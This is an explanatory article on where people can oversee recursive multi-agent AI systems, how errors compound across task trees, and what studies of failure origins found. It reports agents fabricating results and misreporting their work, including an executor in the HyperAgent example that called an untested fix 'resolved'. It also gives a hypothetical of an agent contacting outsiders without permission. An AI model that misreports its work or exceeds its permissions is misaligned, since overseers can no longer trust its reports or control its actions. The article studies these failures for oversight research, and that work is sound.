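# Where Human Oversight Can Attach in AI Agent Systems That Divide Tasks Recursively

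## What is a task tree, and what does it mean to oversee one?

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes a step, and the program carries it out with a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter, then returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or the program hits a limit. For work too long or too varied for one loop, developers let an agent split the task, pass the pieces to other agents and combine their results. If those agents may also split their pieces, the tasks form a *task tree*.

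Overseeing a task tree means inspecting the work at one or more places in it, with the power to correct or stop it. He, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* that most existing systems show people only the final answer or, at best, a rough list of steps. The larger the tree, the more of the work is hidden from someone who reads only the answer.

### A report with thirteen nodes

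Suppose a city council asks an AI system for a research report on its bus fleet. The agent that receives the request splits it into three subtasks, and the agents that receive those split each into three again:

- Should the city replace its diesel buses with electric ones?
  - Cost: purchase price, energy, maintenance
  - Service: winter range, charging time, breakdowns
  - Emissions: exhaust, power generation, battery manufacture

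Every task in this tree is a *node*. The council's question is the *root*, and the nine tasks that agents carry out without further splitting are the *leaves*. With the three subtasks in between, that makes 13 nodes. *Depth* counts the splits between a node and the root, so the leaves sit at depth 2. (Some authors count the root as level one, which makes the same tree three deep.)

A *planner* is an agent that splits a task and assigns the pieces, and an *executor* is an agent that carries out a piece. A planner that also tracks progress is often called an *orchestrator*. The same model can fill all of these roles. Developer documentation such as Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* uses *subagent* for a separate agent that a main agent starts for a focused subtask. A *handoff* is a message that passes a task, a result or context from one agent to another. A *merge* is the step that combines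 the results of several subtasks into an answer to the task above them. The bus report needs four merges, one for each subtask and one at the root.

In real systems, the branches are not always independent. The agent working on maintenance costs may need the breakdown figures from another branch. For this reason, He and colleagues draw plans as graphs, with arrows wherever one subtask needs the output of another. The tree is still a fair picture of who delegated what to whom.

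### How the tree grows

The recursive procedure is short, and every agent in the tree follows it:

1. Read the task and either solve it directly or split it. An agent that solves it directly is a leaf and returns its result.
2. To split it, write a plan that names the subtasks.
3. Delegate each subtask to a new agent, which starts again at step 1 unless the tree has reached its depth limit.
4. Collect the results as they come back.
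5. Merge them into one answer and return it to the agent above, or to the person if this is the root.

Let A(x, d) be the answer to a task x at depth d, and let D be the depth limit. Then A(x, d) = solve(x) if the agent handles x directly or if d = D. Otherwise A(x, d) = merge(A(x₁, d+1), …, A(xₙ, d+1)), where x₁ to xₙ are the subtasks. If every task above depth D splits into b subtasks, the tree has 1 + b + b² + … + b^D nodes. The tree for the bus report has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes. One more round of splitting would bring the total to 40, and a mistake in any of them may end up in the report.

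A fixed planner-executor system splits a task only once. The planner writes a list of subtasks, the executors work through it, and nothing revises the list if an item turns out to be too hard. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) calls this plan-and-execute and notes that the whole task fails if even one subtask is beyond the executor's ability. In the paper's alternative, the executor first tries the task as it stands. If it reports failure, a planner writes a short plan, typically of three to five steps, and the procedure repeats for each step. The plan also specifies how to combine the results. Steps joined by AND must all succeed, while only one of the steps joined by OR has to. For example, an agent that could not establish the winter range of electric buses might get the plan "find figures from operators in cold cities OR find the manufacturers' test data".

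With GPT-3.5, now a very old model, this raised the success rate from 27% under plan-and-execute to 52% in a crafting game, and from 17% to 44% on a simulated shopping site. The executor's own assessment of its work triggers a split. Prasad and colleagues found that this assessment closely matched true success in their environments, but there the game or shop defines what counts as done, and a research report comes with no such definition.

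In later systems, agents can delegate without failing first. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models to call a function that starts a copy of the same model on a subtask. The model chooses how many subtasks to create and how to word them. The resulting trees differed by kind of work. On questions about very long transcripts, nearly all the successful runs used a single layer of children, each reading a chunk. On chained web-research questions, the deepest branch averaged 2.9 levels, even among tasks that a single agent could also solve. In a synthetic crafting game, 83.9% of delegated subtasks ran at the same time as others, compared with 1.6% in web research, where each question depends on the previous answer.

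An overseer can review a fixed plan in full before any work starts, but if the tree grows as it runs, only the first split exists at that point. A council officer who approves "cost, service, emissions" has therefore not approved the nine leaves, because no agent has written them yet.

Many deployed systems are shallower than the research ones. A May 2026 comparison by Gandhi and colleagues lists the coding agents Claude Code and Codex as delegating one level deep. The open-source agent program OpenClaw has a configurable depth limit. Only agents shallower than the limit can start children and inspect their status, and each can have up to five active children by default. A limit of two levels below the root therefore allows 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents at once.

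### Where a person can attach

An *attachment point* is a place in the tree where a person can inspect, correct, approve or stop the work. There are seven kinds, listed in the order the work reaches them. The power to stop the work is listed last because it applies throughout.

| Attachment point | Number in the bus report | What a person can see there | What a person can change there |
|---|---|---|---|
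| Task statement | 1 | The request as the root agent will read it | Wording, scope, budget, forbidden actions |
| Plan | 4, one per split | The subtasks, their order, the agent for each | Add, drop, reword or reorder subtasks |
| Handoffs | 24: 12 tasks down, 12 results up | What one agent passes to another | The message and the permissions that go with it |
| Leaf actions | 9 leaves, many actions each | Searches, calculations, edits, messages to outsiders | Approve, refuse or redo an action |
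| Merges | 4 | The results going in and the answer coming out | Return a result for more work, or rewrite the answer |
| Final result | 1 | The finished report | Accept it, reject it or ask for a revision |
| Power to stop | All 13 nodes, singly or together | Whatever the system displays as it runs | Pause or end the work, withdraw permissions |

It is easy to overlook how much a task statement leaves undecided. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to handle someone's travel, with no spending limit and no indication of whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. The council's question also does not specify how many years the cost comparison should cover, so some agent in the cost branch will have to choose a number.

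He and colleagues built a prototype that gives a person fairly complete access to the plan. Each subtask appears as a card showing its assigned agent, status, inputs, outputs and, once it has run, a log of what the agent did. A person can edit the cards directly, run one subtask alone, or select part of the plan and ask in plain words for a new version. The planner then receives only that part and the inputs and outputs it must preserve, which protects the rest of the plan from unintended changes.

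A handoff passes on authority and responsibility along with a description of the work, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Zhu and Cai argue that an agent further down should never hold more permission than the person at the top meant to grant. Someone reading a handoff can therefore check whether the message still describes the right task and whether the access that comes with it is wider than the task needs. AGDebugger, an earlier tool mentioned by He and colleagues, lets a person edit messages between agents. A handoff can also include a test. In the system that Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, the parent agent writes weighted success criteria for each subtask before the child starts, and the criteria then stay fixed. The criteria were designed for training, but they would also give a human reader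 something specific to object to.

A person overseeing the leaves of the tree sees the work itself, and a large amount of it. Zhu and Cai note that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, while someone who watches every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

A merge gives an overseer a limited view of the work below it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a design in which a child works in its own context and returns only its answer. The agent that writes the cost chapter would then receive a figure for maintenance without the searches behind it. A person who inspects the merge sees no more than that agent does, unless the system keeps the child's log and shows it. The final result is likewise only the output of the root's merge, without the work behind it.

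A person's power to stop an agent depends on timing. Zhu and Cai observe that if the agent asks after it has already done something irreversible, the person is only being notified and has no control. They want systems to let a person pause the run, revoke credentials and restore a safe state. A milder measure is to stop the tree from growing. In OpenClaw, lowering the depth cap removes the delegation tools from agents that are already running.

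### Three things oversight may aim at

Someone overseeing at any of these points may be trying to ensure that the result is correct, that the side effects are acceptable, or that the work matches what the person who set the task wanted. People often conflate these goals, but a tree can meet one and miss another.

Even if every figure in the bus report is right, an agent on the breakdowns leaf may have got its figures by writing to transit operators in the council's name without permission. An overseer couldn't tell this from the report, because the side effect lies in the leaf's actions. Tomašev and colleagues say that irreversible actions, such as sending an external email, executing a trade or deleting a database, need stricter limits than writing a draft that can be discarded. Zhu and Cai ask evaluators to count separately the tasks that an agent technically completed, those it completed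 within policy, and those that outside evidence confirms.

Or suppose the figures are right and no agent overstepped, but the council wanted to know whether to buy electric buses in next year's budget, and the report compares costs over fifteen years. Tomašev and colleagues describe how this can happen when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third. Each agent carries out any instruction that does not trigger a safety rule, so a small mismatch with the original intent passes down the chain unchallenged. Checking any single leaf would not reveal the mismatch, because each leaf did what its handoff asked.

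### Ten thousand agents

There can be a great deal to oversee. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reported that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it for about 88 hours, and that a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or more than eight a second on average. Someone reading one message every ten seconds, without sleep, would need over ten months to read them all.

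The case is evidence about scale more than about task trees. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that could communicate within each group, but does not say that they divided the problem recursively. It reports that staff gave the groups different versions of the problem, some aimed at a proof and some at a disproof. When about 100 agents solved a related, easier problem, staff moved agents over from other work and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. In the terms used here, people worked on the task statements and some of the handoffs. Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, checked the result after a different OpenAI model spent another 17 hours formalizing it.

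That check settled whether the proof was correct, but it could not resolve the dispute that followed over how the work had come about. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been putting drafts on a closely related problem into Codex, asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them or had access to them. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the use of its products had helped improve its models.

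### Scalable oversight and factored cognition

*Scalable oversight* means methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they cannot judge unaided. The work may be too long to read, as with those messages, or too difficult to assess. Lean solved the problem for one proof because mathematics can be written in a form that a machine can check, but a report on buses cannot be. Some proposals have one AI system criticise another for a human judge. Others break the work down until a person can judge each part. One of these, iterated amplification, trains a model on answers that people reach with AI help on the subquestions.

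This second group of proposals is based on *factored cognition*, which *Factored Cognition*, a guide from the research non-profit Ought, defines as breaking sophisticated reasoning into small and mostly independent tasks. The guide calls a program that specifies how to do this a *recipe*. Ought is interested in the approach because people can supervise each step of a system if they understand the steps, whereas they can judge only the final results of a system trained on those alone. The approach does not depend on AI, and crowdsourcing systems such as Turkomatic applied a similar idea to human workers.

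Developers usually split tasks for reasons other than factored cognition, even though the resulting task tree looks like it. Gandhi and colleagues give as reasons a fresh context for each agent, smaller problems and the speed of working in parallel. None of these requires that a person be able to check a piece. Battery manufacture may be a convenient unit of work for an agent, even though the council may need an engineer to tell whether the answer is right.

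## How do errors multiply as a task is divided?

The simplest model of a task tree assumes that the whole is right only if every node is right, that each agent has the same probability p of getting its node right, and that mistakes are independent. The probabilities then multiply, so a tree of n nodes is right with probability pⁿ. The bus report has 13 nodes. If each is right 97% of the time, the whole report is right with probability 0.97¹³, or about 0.67. Another round of splitting brings the tree to 40 nodes and lowers the probability to about 0.30. For a 13-node report to be right 95% of the time, agents could make only about one mistake in 250 nodes, instead of one in 33.

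Even if the mistakes are not independent, the chance of at least one is at most the sum of the separate chances, which here is 13 × 0.03 = 0.39. The report also cannot be right more often than any one node. So the probability that the bus report is right is between 0.61, if no two mistakes ever fall in the same report, and 0.97, if the mistakes always occur together.

If a checker reviews each node and repairs a share d of the mistakes, the error rate per node falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − d). With d = 0.8, it falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the whole report is right with probability 0.994¹³, or about 0.92.

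*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a preprint that compares agent systems with gene regulation, states these results as bounds on *error amplification*. This is the failure rate of the whole task divided by that of one worker. With n workers and no check, amplification is at most n. A central reviewer that detects a share d of errors lowers the bound to n(1 − d). In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software change, and each errs 10% of the time. The combined change fails 27.1% of the time without review and about 14.3% of the time if a reviewer catches half the errors.

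These formulas assume that the checker never makes a correct result wrong. If it did this to one correct result in a hundred, the bus report would be right with probability 0.81 instead of 0.92, and nearly half the benefit of checking would be lost.

### Is p really constant?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same reasoning to single agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had measured how often agents completed 170 tasks, mostly in software, and how long the same tasks took people. Ord found that a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

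Ord later changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls as an agent gets further into a task. But Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose that agents get each step right 99% of the time in half the tasks and 90% of the time in the other half. Tasks of ten steps then succeed 63% of the time on average. Tasks of twenty steps succeed 47% of the time, more than the 39% that squaring 63% gives, even though the risk per step never changes within any task.

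Zhao also tested directly whether p stays the same when a task gets longer. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the result of the one before. Each of 100 chains came in a 24-step and a 48-step version, with the same first 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Spread evenly over the steps, the error rate rose from 0.6% to 1.4% per step. In a follow-up experiment, most of the effect on this model came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

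So p depends on how much an agent has to read and do, and splitting a task raises n but may also raise p. A calculation that holds p fixed always favours the smaller tree, so it can't show whether a particular split is worth making.

### Plans, shared blind spots and spare branches

The basic model treats all 13 nodes alike, but a mistake in a plan does more damage than a mistake in a leaf. If the root agent misreads the council's question, all nine leaves may answer their own questions correctly and still produce nothing useful. A checker that compares each leaf's result with its handoff will pass all nine. The chance that no agent makes a mistake is still pⁿ, but a planning mistake can ruin more work and escape checks on the leaves. If checks with d = 0.8 cover only the leaves, and the four nodes that plan and merge go unchecked, the report is right with probability 0.97⁴ × 0.994⁹, or about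 0.84.

Handoffs are a further source of error. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) tested whether they fail independently, using 1,012 records of multi-agent runs with labelled failures. If they do, and each goes wrong with probability q, then at least one of h handoffs goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − q)ʰ, so runs with more handoffs should go wrong more often. They did, though nearly all the evidence came from one agent framework, because the number of handoffs hardly varied in most of the others. The estimated error rate was about one handoff in sixteen. At that rate, the chance that agents understand all 12 downward handoffs in the bus report is about 0.47. That is probably too pessimistic, because runs that are already failing produce extra handoffs, which inflates the estimated error rate, and an agent that has misunderstood its task usually still returns something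 usable.

Correlated errors weaken checks. Suppose that on 20% of tasks the checker would pass a wrong answer. If these tasks have nothing to do with the ones the worker gets wrong, d is 0.8 as before. But a checker built on the same model as the worker may find the same things plausible. Banu writes the probability that a mistake gets through as

em + ρ√(e(1 − e)m(1 − m)),

where e is the worker's error rate, m is the rate at which the checker would miss an error, and ρ is the correlation between the two. With e = 0.03, m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.2, the result is about 0.020 instead of 0.006. The checker now catches about a third of the mistakes instead of four fifths, and the bus report is right with probability 0.77 instead of 0.92. At a correlation of about 0.35, it catches none at all. There is an old precedent for this in software engineering. Banu cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy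 Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

Some trees can succeed more often than the model predicts, because steps joined by OR, as in ADaPT's plans, need only one success among them. If b branches each succeed independently with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵇ. For example, if two ways of finding the winter range of electric buses each have a 70% chance of working, there is a 91% chance that at least one works, but only a 49% chance that both do. This helps only if the successful branch can be identified. If the two branches return different ranges, the agent that merges them may choose the wrong one.

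### How an error changes on its way up

A mistake may also grow or shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a chain of d agents, each of which gives a wrong result with probability V when someone attacks the system, and derives a failure probability of at most 1 − (1 − V)ᵈ. This is the basic model again, and the paper calls it only a coarse upper bound because later agents can partly make up for earlier errors.

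Agents can also reinforce an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an agent as more likely to adopt a false statement when several other agents repeat it. If each of three agents alone would persuade it with probability 0.3, all three together do so with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. When branches are merged, three that rely on the same wrong figure can therefore look like three confirmations of it.

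Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure this behaviour instead of assuming it. They run an agent system on the same question twice, once with a planted error, and score how much each agent's input and output change between runs. From many such pairs they estimate how strongly each agent responds to a disturbance in its input. They multiply these responses along each path through the system and add the products. If three agents in a chain each halve a disturbance, an eighth of it reaches the end. If each enlarges it by a fifth, it ends up about 1.7 times as large.

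Across three models and six ways of arranging the agents, this method predicted which conditions let errors spread most, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. A regression that predicted the outcome directly reached 0.47. The method predicts how much the final answer will change, not whether it will be wrong. Still, it suggests that checking an agent's output helps more when the agents that read it would pass a mistake on than when they would usually correct it.

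### Voting at every step

John von Neumann showed in 1956 how to build reliable circuits from unreliable components by having several copies of a component do the same job. Rong He points out that a task tree has no such copies. The children of a node work on different subtasks, so none of them can stand in for another. To get the same protection, a system has to run each node several times.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system gives every move to a fresh agent, which sees the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent returns the next move and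 the resulting position. For each move, the system keeps collecting answers until one is k votes ahead of every other.

To see how well this works, take the worst case, in which every wrong vote is for the same wrong answer. Consider any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with w + k votes against w. Its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now swap right and wrong throughout. This gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by the same margin, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The right answer therefore wins with probability

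1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

In other words, voting raises the odds of being right to the power k. An agent that is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1. If an answer needs a lead of three votes, the odds become 99³, or 970,299 to 1. The probability that the whole run is right is the per-step probability raised to the power 1,048,575:

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that the whole run is right |
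|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.04 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.06 | about 1 in 970,000 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 4.08 | about 1 in 96 million | 0.99 |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 to 4 takes a third more votes and turns a run that will probably fail into one that will almost certainly succeed. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a correct step by 99.

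For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is now old, and set k = 3. They had first measured the model's error rate on a sample of moves and calculated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success, which requires fewer than about four errors per thousand moves. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The model's error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, unlike the rate in Zhao's chains, where each prompt held the whole list of numbers.

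The formula assumes that votes are independent, but they were not entirely independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run, but this happened more often. Many of these double errors involved unusually long or badly formatted answers, so the system discarded such answers and asked again. One move still took 18 rounds to decide. Voting makes a right answer less likely on a step where agents prefer a wrong one. If p is 0.4, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of a right answer to about one in six, so one such step in a million would be enough to ruin the run.

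The agents also didn't have to work out how to divide the task. The researchers fixed the size of a step in advance and included in every prompt a strategy that solves the puzzle. Each position then had one right move, and agents that found it would write the same thing, so a program could count votes by exact match.

Little of this carries over to the bus report. Two agents asked for the maintenance cost of an electric bus might return $0.41 and $0.44 per kilometre, and both could be right if the figures come from different years or cities. There is also no single right way to split the council's question. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution* (following a plan) from *insight* (coming up with one), and their result is about execution. They tried a recursive version too, in which some agents proposed ways to split a task and others voted on the proposals. They report promising early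 results on multiplying large numbers, where a right answer is again easy to recognise.

### Checks that fill in for one another

Overlapping checks are another way to add protection. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) analyse them in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* using the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which add extra digits to a message so that a receiver can work out missing digits from the ones that arrived. Here, the digits are small true-or-false claims about the work, such as "step 3 of this proof is valid". One agent judges each claim alone and may abstain. Other agents check small groups of claims together and may also fail to return a verdict.

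Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Step 3 contains a slip: it says that 2k + 2j equals 2(k + j + 1). The agents judging steps 1 and 2 find them valid, while those judging steps 3 and 4 abstain. There are three group checks:

- Check A covers steps 1, 2 and 3, and fails.
- Check B covers steps 2, 3 and 4, and runs out of time.
- Check C covers steps 1 and 4, and passes.

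A group check passes only if every step in the group is valid, so C's pass shows that step 4 is valid. A failed check shows only that at least one step in the group is wrong. Since steps 1 and 2 are already known to be valid, A's failure must come from step 3. Together, the checks locate a flaw that no single agent had identified. A pass is more informative than a failure here, because it settles every step in the group, while a failure settles a step only when all the others in the group are known to be valid.

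Small changes leave the flaw unresolved. If A runs out of time as well, no working check covers step 3. If A finds the flaw but sends its message in a form the receiver can't use, the result is lost. If the agent judging step 2 abstains, A's failure could come from either step 2 or step 3, and more rounds of messages won't show which. Coding theorists call a group of unresolved steps like this a *stopping set*, because every check that could resolve one step needs another step in the group resolved first. Running the same checks for longer doesn't help, but adding a check that covers only part of the group can. In this case a check on steps 1 and 2 alone would pass, which would settle step 2 and then, through A, step 3.

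For large networks, a method called *density evolution* tracks the share of unresolved claims from one round to the next. The classic case from coding theory, which the model includes, is the easiest to write down. Suppose that each claim belongs to three checks, that each check covers six claims, and that a check can work out any one of its claims once it knows the other five. Let a be the share of claims on which the first agent abstained, and x the share of messages about claims that are still unresolved. After one more round, the new value is

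a(1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

A message stays unresolved only if the first agent abstained and each of the claim's other two checks is missing at least one of its other five claims. If agents abstain on 40% of claims, repeating this calculation brings x down to zero. If they abstain on 45%, x stops falling at about 0.36. A small drop in the agents' reliability can therefore leave much of the work unresolved. Real checks, such as software tests, behave more like A, B and C than like this idealised case, and the paper derives separate equations for them. It also shows that abstaining judges, checks without a verdict and lost messages have different effects, so a single reliability figure can't replace the three.

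All of this assumes that every check is *sound*, meaning that it never passes wrong work, though it may fail to return a verdict. The model also leaves out correlated failures, such as two agents built on the same model abstaining on the same claim. Under these assumptions, the network may leave some claims unresolved but never accepts a wrong one, and a person can see exactly which claims still need attention. A proof checker such as Lean is close to sound. A set of software tests is not, because a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Neither is an agent asked whether a maintenance estimate looks reasonable.

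One false verdict can make the method place a flaw in a correct step. Suppose the agent judging step 3 wrongly declares it valid, and the agent judging step 2 abstains. Check A still fails, and the network treats steps 1 and 3 as valid, so the same rule that found the flaw before now wrongly places it in step 2.

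## Where do mistakes enter in planner-executor agents?

The finished work is a poor guide to where a mistake entered. Suppose the root agent in the bus example writes in its plan that the city runs 40 buses, when it runs 140. The agents below copy the number into their own calculations, and the first thing that looks wrong is the total cost on the last page. The *origin* of a mistake is the step where it enters, here the plan. Its *symptom* is the later step where it becomes visible as failure, here the final result. If nobody notices the wrong total, the report is a *silent miss*, meaning wrong work that an agent reports as finished and that nothing flags.

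Researchers look for the source of a mistake by reading *traces*, the logs of what each agent received, wrote and did. They usually choose runs that have already failed, so their results show where failures begin but not how often agents fail.

### Naming a failure without locating it

Early studies mostly sorted failures by type. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a taxonomy called MAST. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five agent systems and based the categories on what they saw. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. Three annotators refined the definitions until their separate labels agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces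 from seven systems.

"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" found that repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures it identified, mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions 13.2%, and incorrect verification 9.1%. Such counts can help developers decide what to fix. In ChatDev, a system of agents that imitates a software company, the reviewers mostly made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task improved ChatDev's success rate by 15.6%.

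MAST labels such as "incorrect verification" describe symptoms, and Cemri and colleagues warn that similar behaviour can have different causes. An agent may lack a fact it needs because another agent withheld it, because it received the fact and ignored it, or because the system dropped it from the conversation. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) assigned MAST labels to 95 failed runs and traced each failure to its origin. Of the 44 runs with incorrect verification, 16 failures began with a wrong decision, 16 with a made-up fact, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation, and two with a defective task statement. A verifier would have had to ask for a source to catch a made-up fact, and to compare the task it was given with the one the user had set to catch a corrupted handoff.

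Another approach is to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for 184 failed runs, a collection called Who&When. The tasks are questions that require web searches, files or calculations. Of these runs, 58 used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and an agent that runs commands. The other 126 used teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each question.

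Zhang and colleagues call an error *decisive* if correcting it would have turned a failed run into a successful one. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τₜ be the run that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct one and adjusting the later steps accordingly. The error at step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0. If several errors qualify, the earliest gets the label.

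Three experts spent 84 hours applying this definition to the collection, nearly half an hour per run, partly because they had to revisit websites to check whether an agent had missed something. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Automatic methods using GPT-4o, now an old model, did much worse. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best for finding the step was right in only 14.2%, compared with an average of about 12% for random guessing.

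### Tracing 95 failures to their origins

Wang and colleagues took 88 of their runs from Who&When and seven from the human-labelled part of the MAST collection, covering six agent systems. A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read each trace from start to finish and filled in a 38-field form without using the human labels. Claude recorded the origin of the failure, defined as the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure, and the symptom, defined as the step where an agent gave the failing output as final or where the run ended. It had to cite a particular step or line for each so that a reader could check it.

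As an illustration, Wang and colleagues analyse a published trace from HyperAgent, a system with a planner and several executors. HyperAgent was fixing a bug in a plotting library that made a slider block other controls. One executor wrote and ran a test script, but the script opened an interactive window, so it printed only a message about fonts. The executor noted that someone would have to operate the plot by hand. It still told the planner that the problem "has been resolved", and added that the output above was "just an example". The planner thanked it for the test results, declared the fix tested and ended the task. The MAST labels for this trace are disobeying a role and withholding information. Wang and colleagues instead place the origin in the handoff, where invented output was mixed with a real observation. A person who read only the planner's conclusion would have thought the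 fix was tested and missed the warning in the executor's report.

In the 95 runs, the origins fell into seven kinds:

| Kind of origin | Runs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 40 | An agent chose wrongly although it had adequate information |
| Fabrication | 25 | An agent asserted a fact or result it had never obtained |
| Misread observation | 10 | An agent misunderstood or dropped something in its input |
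| Coordination | 8 | A handoff between agents went wrong |
| Interface | 7 | A tool or its connection to the agent failed |
| Specification | 4 | The task statement was defective from the start |
| Environment | 1 | An outside system caused the mistake |

In some crude fabrications, agents passed placeholders such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to tools, which then reported success. In 71 runs, the first error was in what an agent knew or intended, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about a web page. The first error was very rarely in an outside system.

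In the Who&When cases, the median mistake occurred early, 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between a mistake and its symptom was 67% of the run. Many runs were short, so the median gap was only 5.5 steps, but the longest gap was 126 steps.

The two systems in Who&When failed in different ways. Only 7% of the Magentic-One failures began with a fabrication, compared with 39% of the CaptainAgent failures. Another 20% of the CaptainAgent failures began before the team started work, typically because the manager passed on a garbled or different question. Someone who compared the first handoff with the original request would have a good chance of noticing the error.

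Claude placed the origin of the failure at the human labellers' decisive step in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs. It placed the origin later in 11 runs, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different mistake had caused the failure. In the remaining 37, it placed the origin earlier, by a median of three steps. In those runs, the plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the agents acted on it at the step the humans had labelled.

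Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, an earlier origin should usually count as the decisive step, because correcting it should also make the run succeed. So in many of these runs, the human labellers may not have looked back far enough, or Claude may have looked back too far. Both sets of labels were made by reading the trace, and only rerunning the tasks with the suspected step corrected could show which is right.

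### Early mistakes, late signs

Coding agents show a similar delay. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 command-line runs by single agents, of which 1,184 failed. Each agent is comparable to one leaf of a task tree. The runs covered 89 tasks, seven models and three agent programs. An AI model drafted the labels, but two people reviewed every failed run and decided each label.

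In each failed run, they marked the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). The median length of these runs was 27 steps. The median time available for recovery was one step, but 39% of the failed runs had none, and 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

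In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong directory. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version control program reported that there was no repository there.

Someone who waits for an error message will often step in after the agent has passed the point of no recovery. The work may still be recoverable, because that point describes what the agent did when left alone. A person who understood the message at step 23 could probably have moved the website to the right place. The harm from stepping in late depends on whether the steps taken in the meantime can be undone, and on how much other work already relies on them.

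Zhao and colleagues traced 57.9% of the decisive errors to information that was available but that the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted. They traced 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill and 9.4% to obstacles in the environment. The most common single cause within these categories was acting on an unchecked assumption, as the website agent did, at 30.7%. Poor use of available information was the largest category for every combination of model and agent program, though its share ranged from 44% to 80%. This fits the findings of Wang and colleagues, who attributed 42% of origins to bad decisions made with adequate information and 11% to misread observations.

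Early errors are also hard to recognise at the time. Zhao and colleagues gave another AI model only the first part of a run and asked whether the agent had already passed the point of no recovery. The model detected 18.2% of such cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given its main requirements. The requirements helped most where agents had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. An action can look sensible to someone who doesn't know what the task demanded, so there is reason to show the original task statement to anyone checking a leaf. Even with the requirements, the model mostly confirmed failures that had already happened and rarely gave advance warning.

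### Evidence that agents did not use

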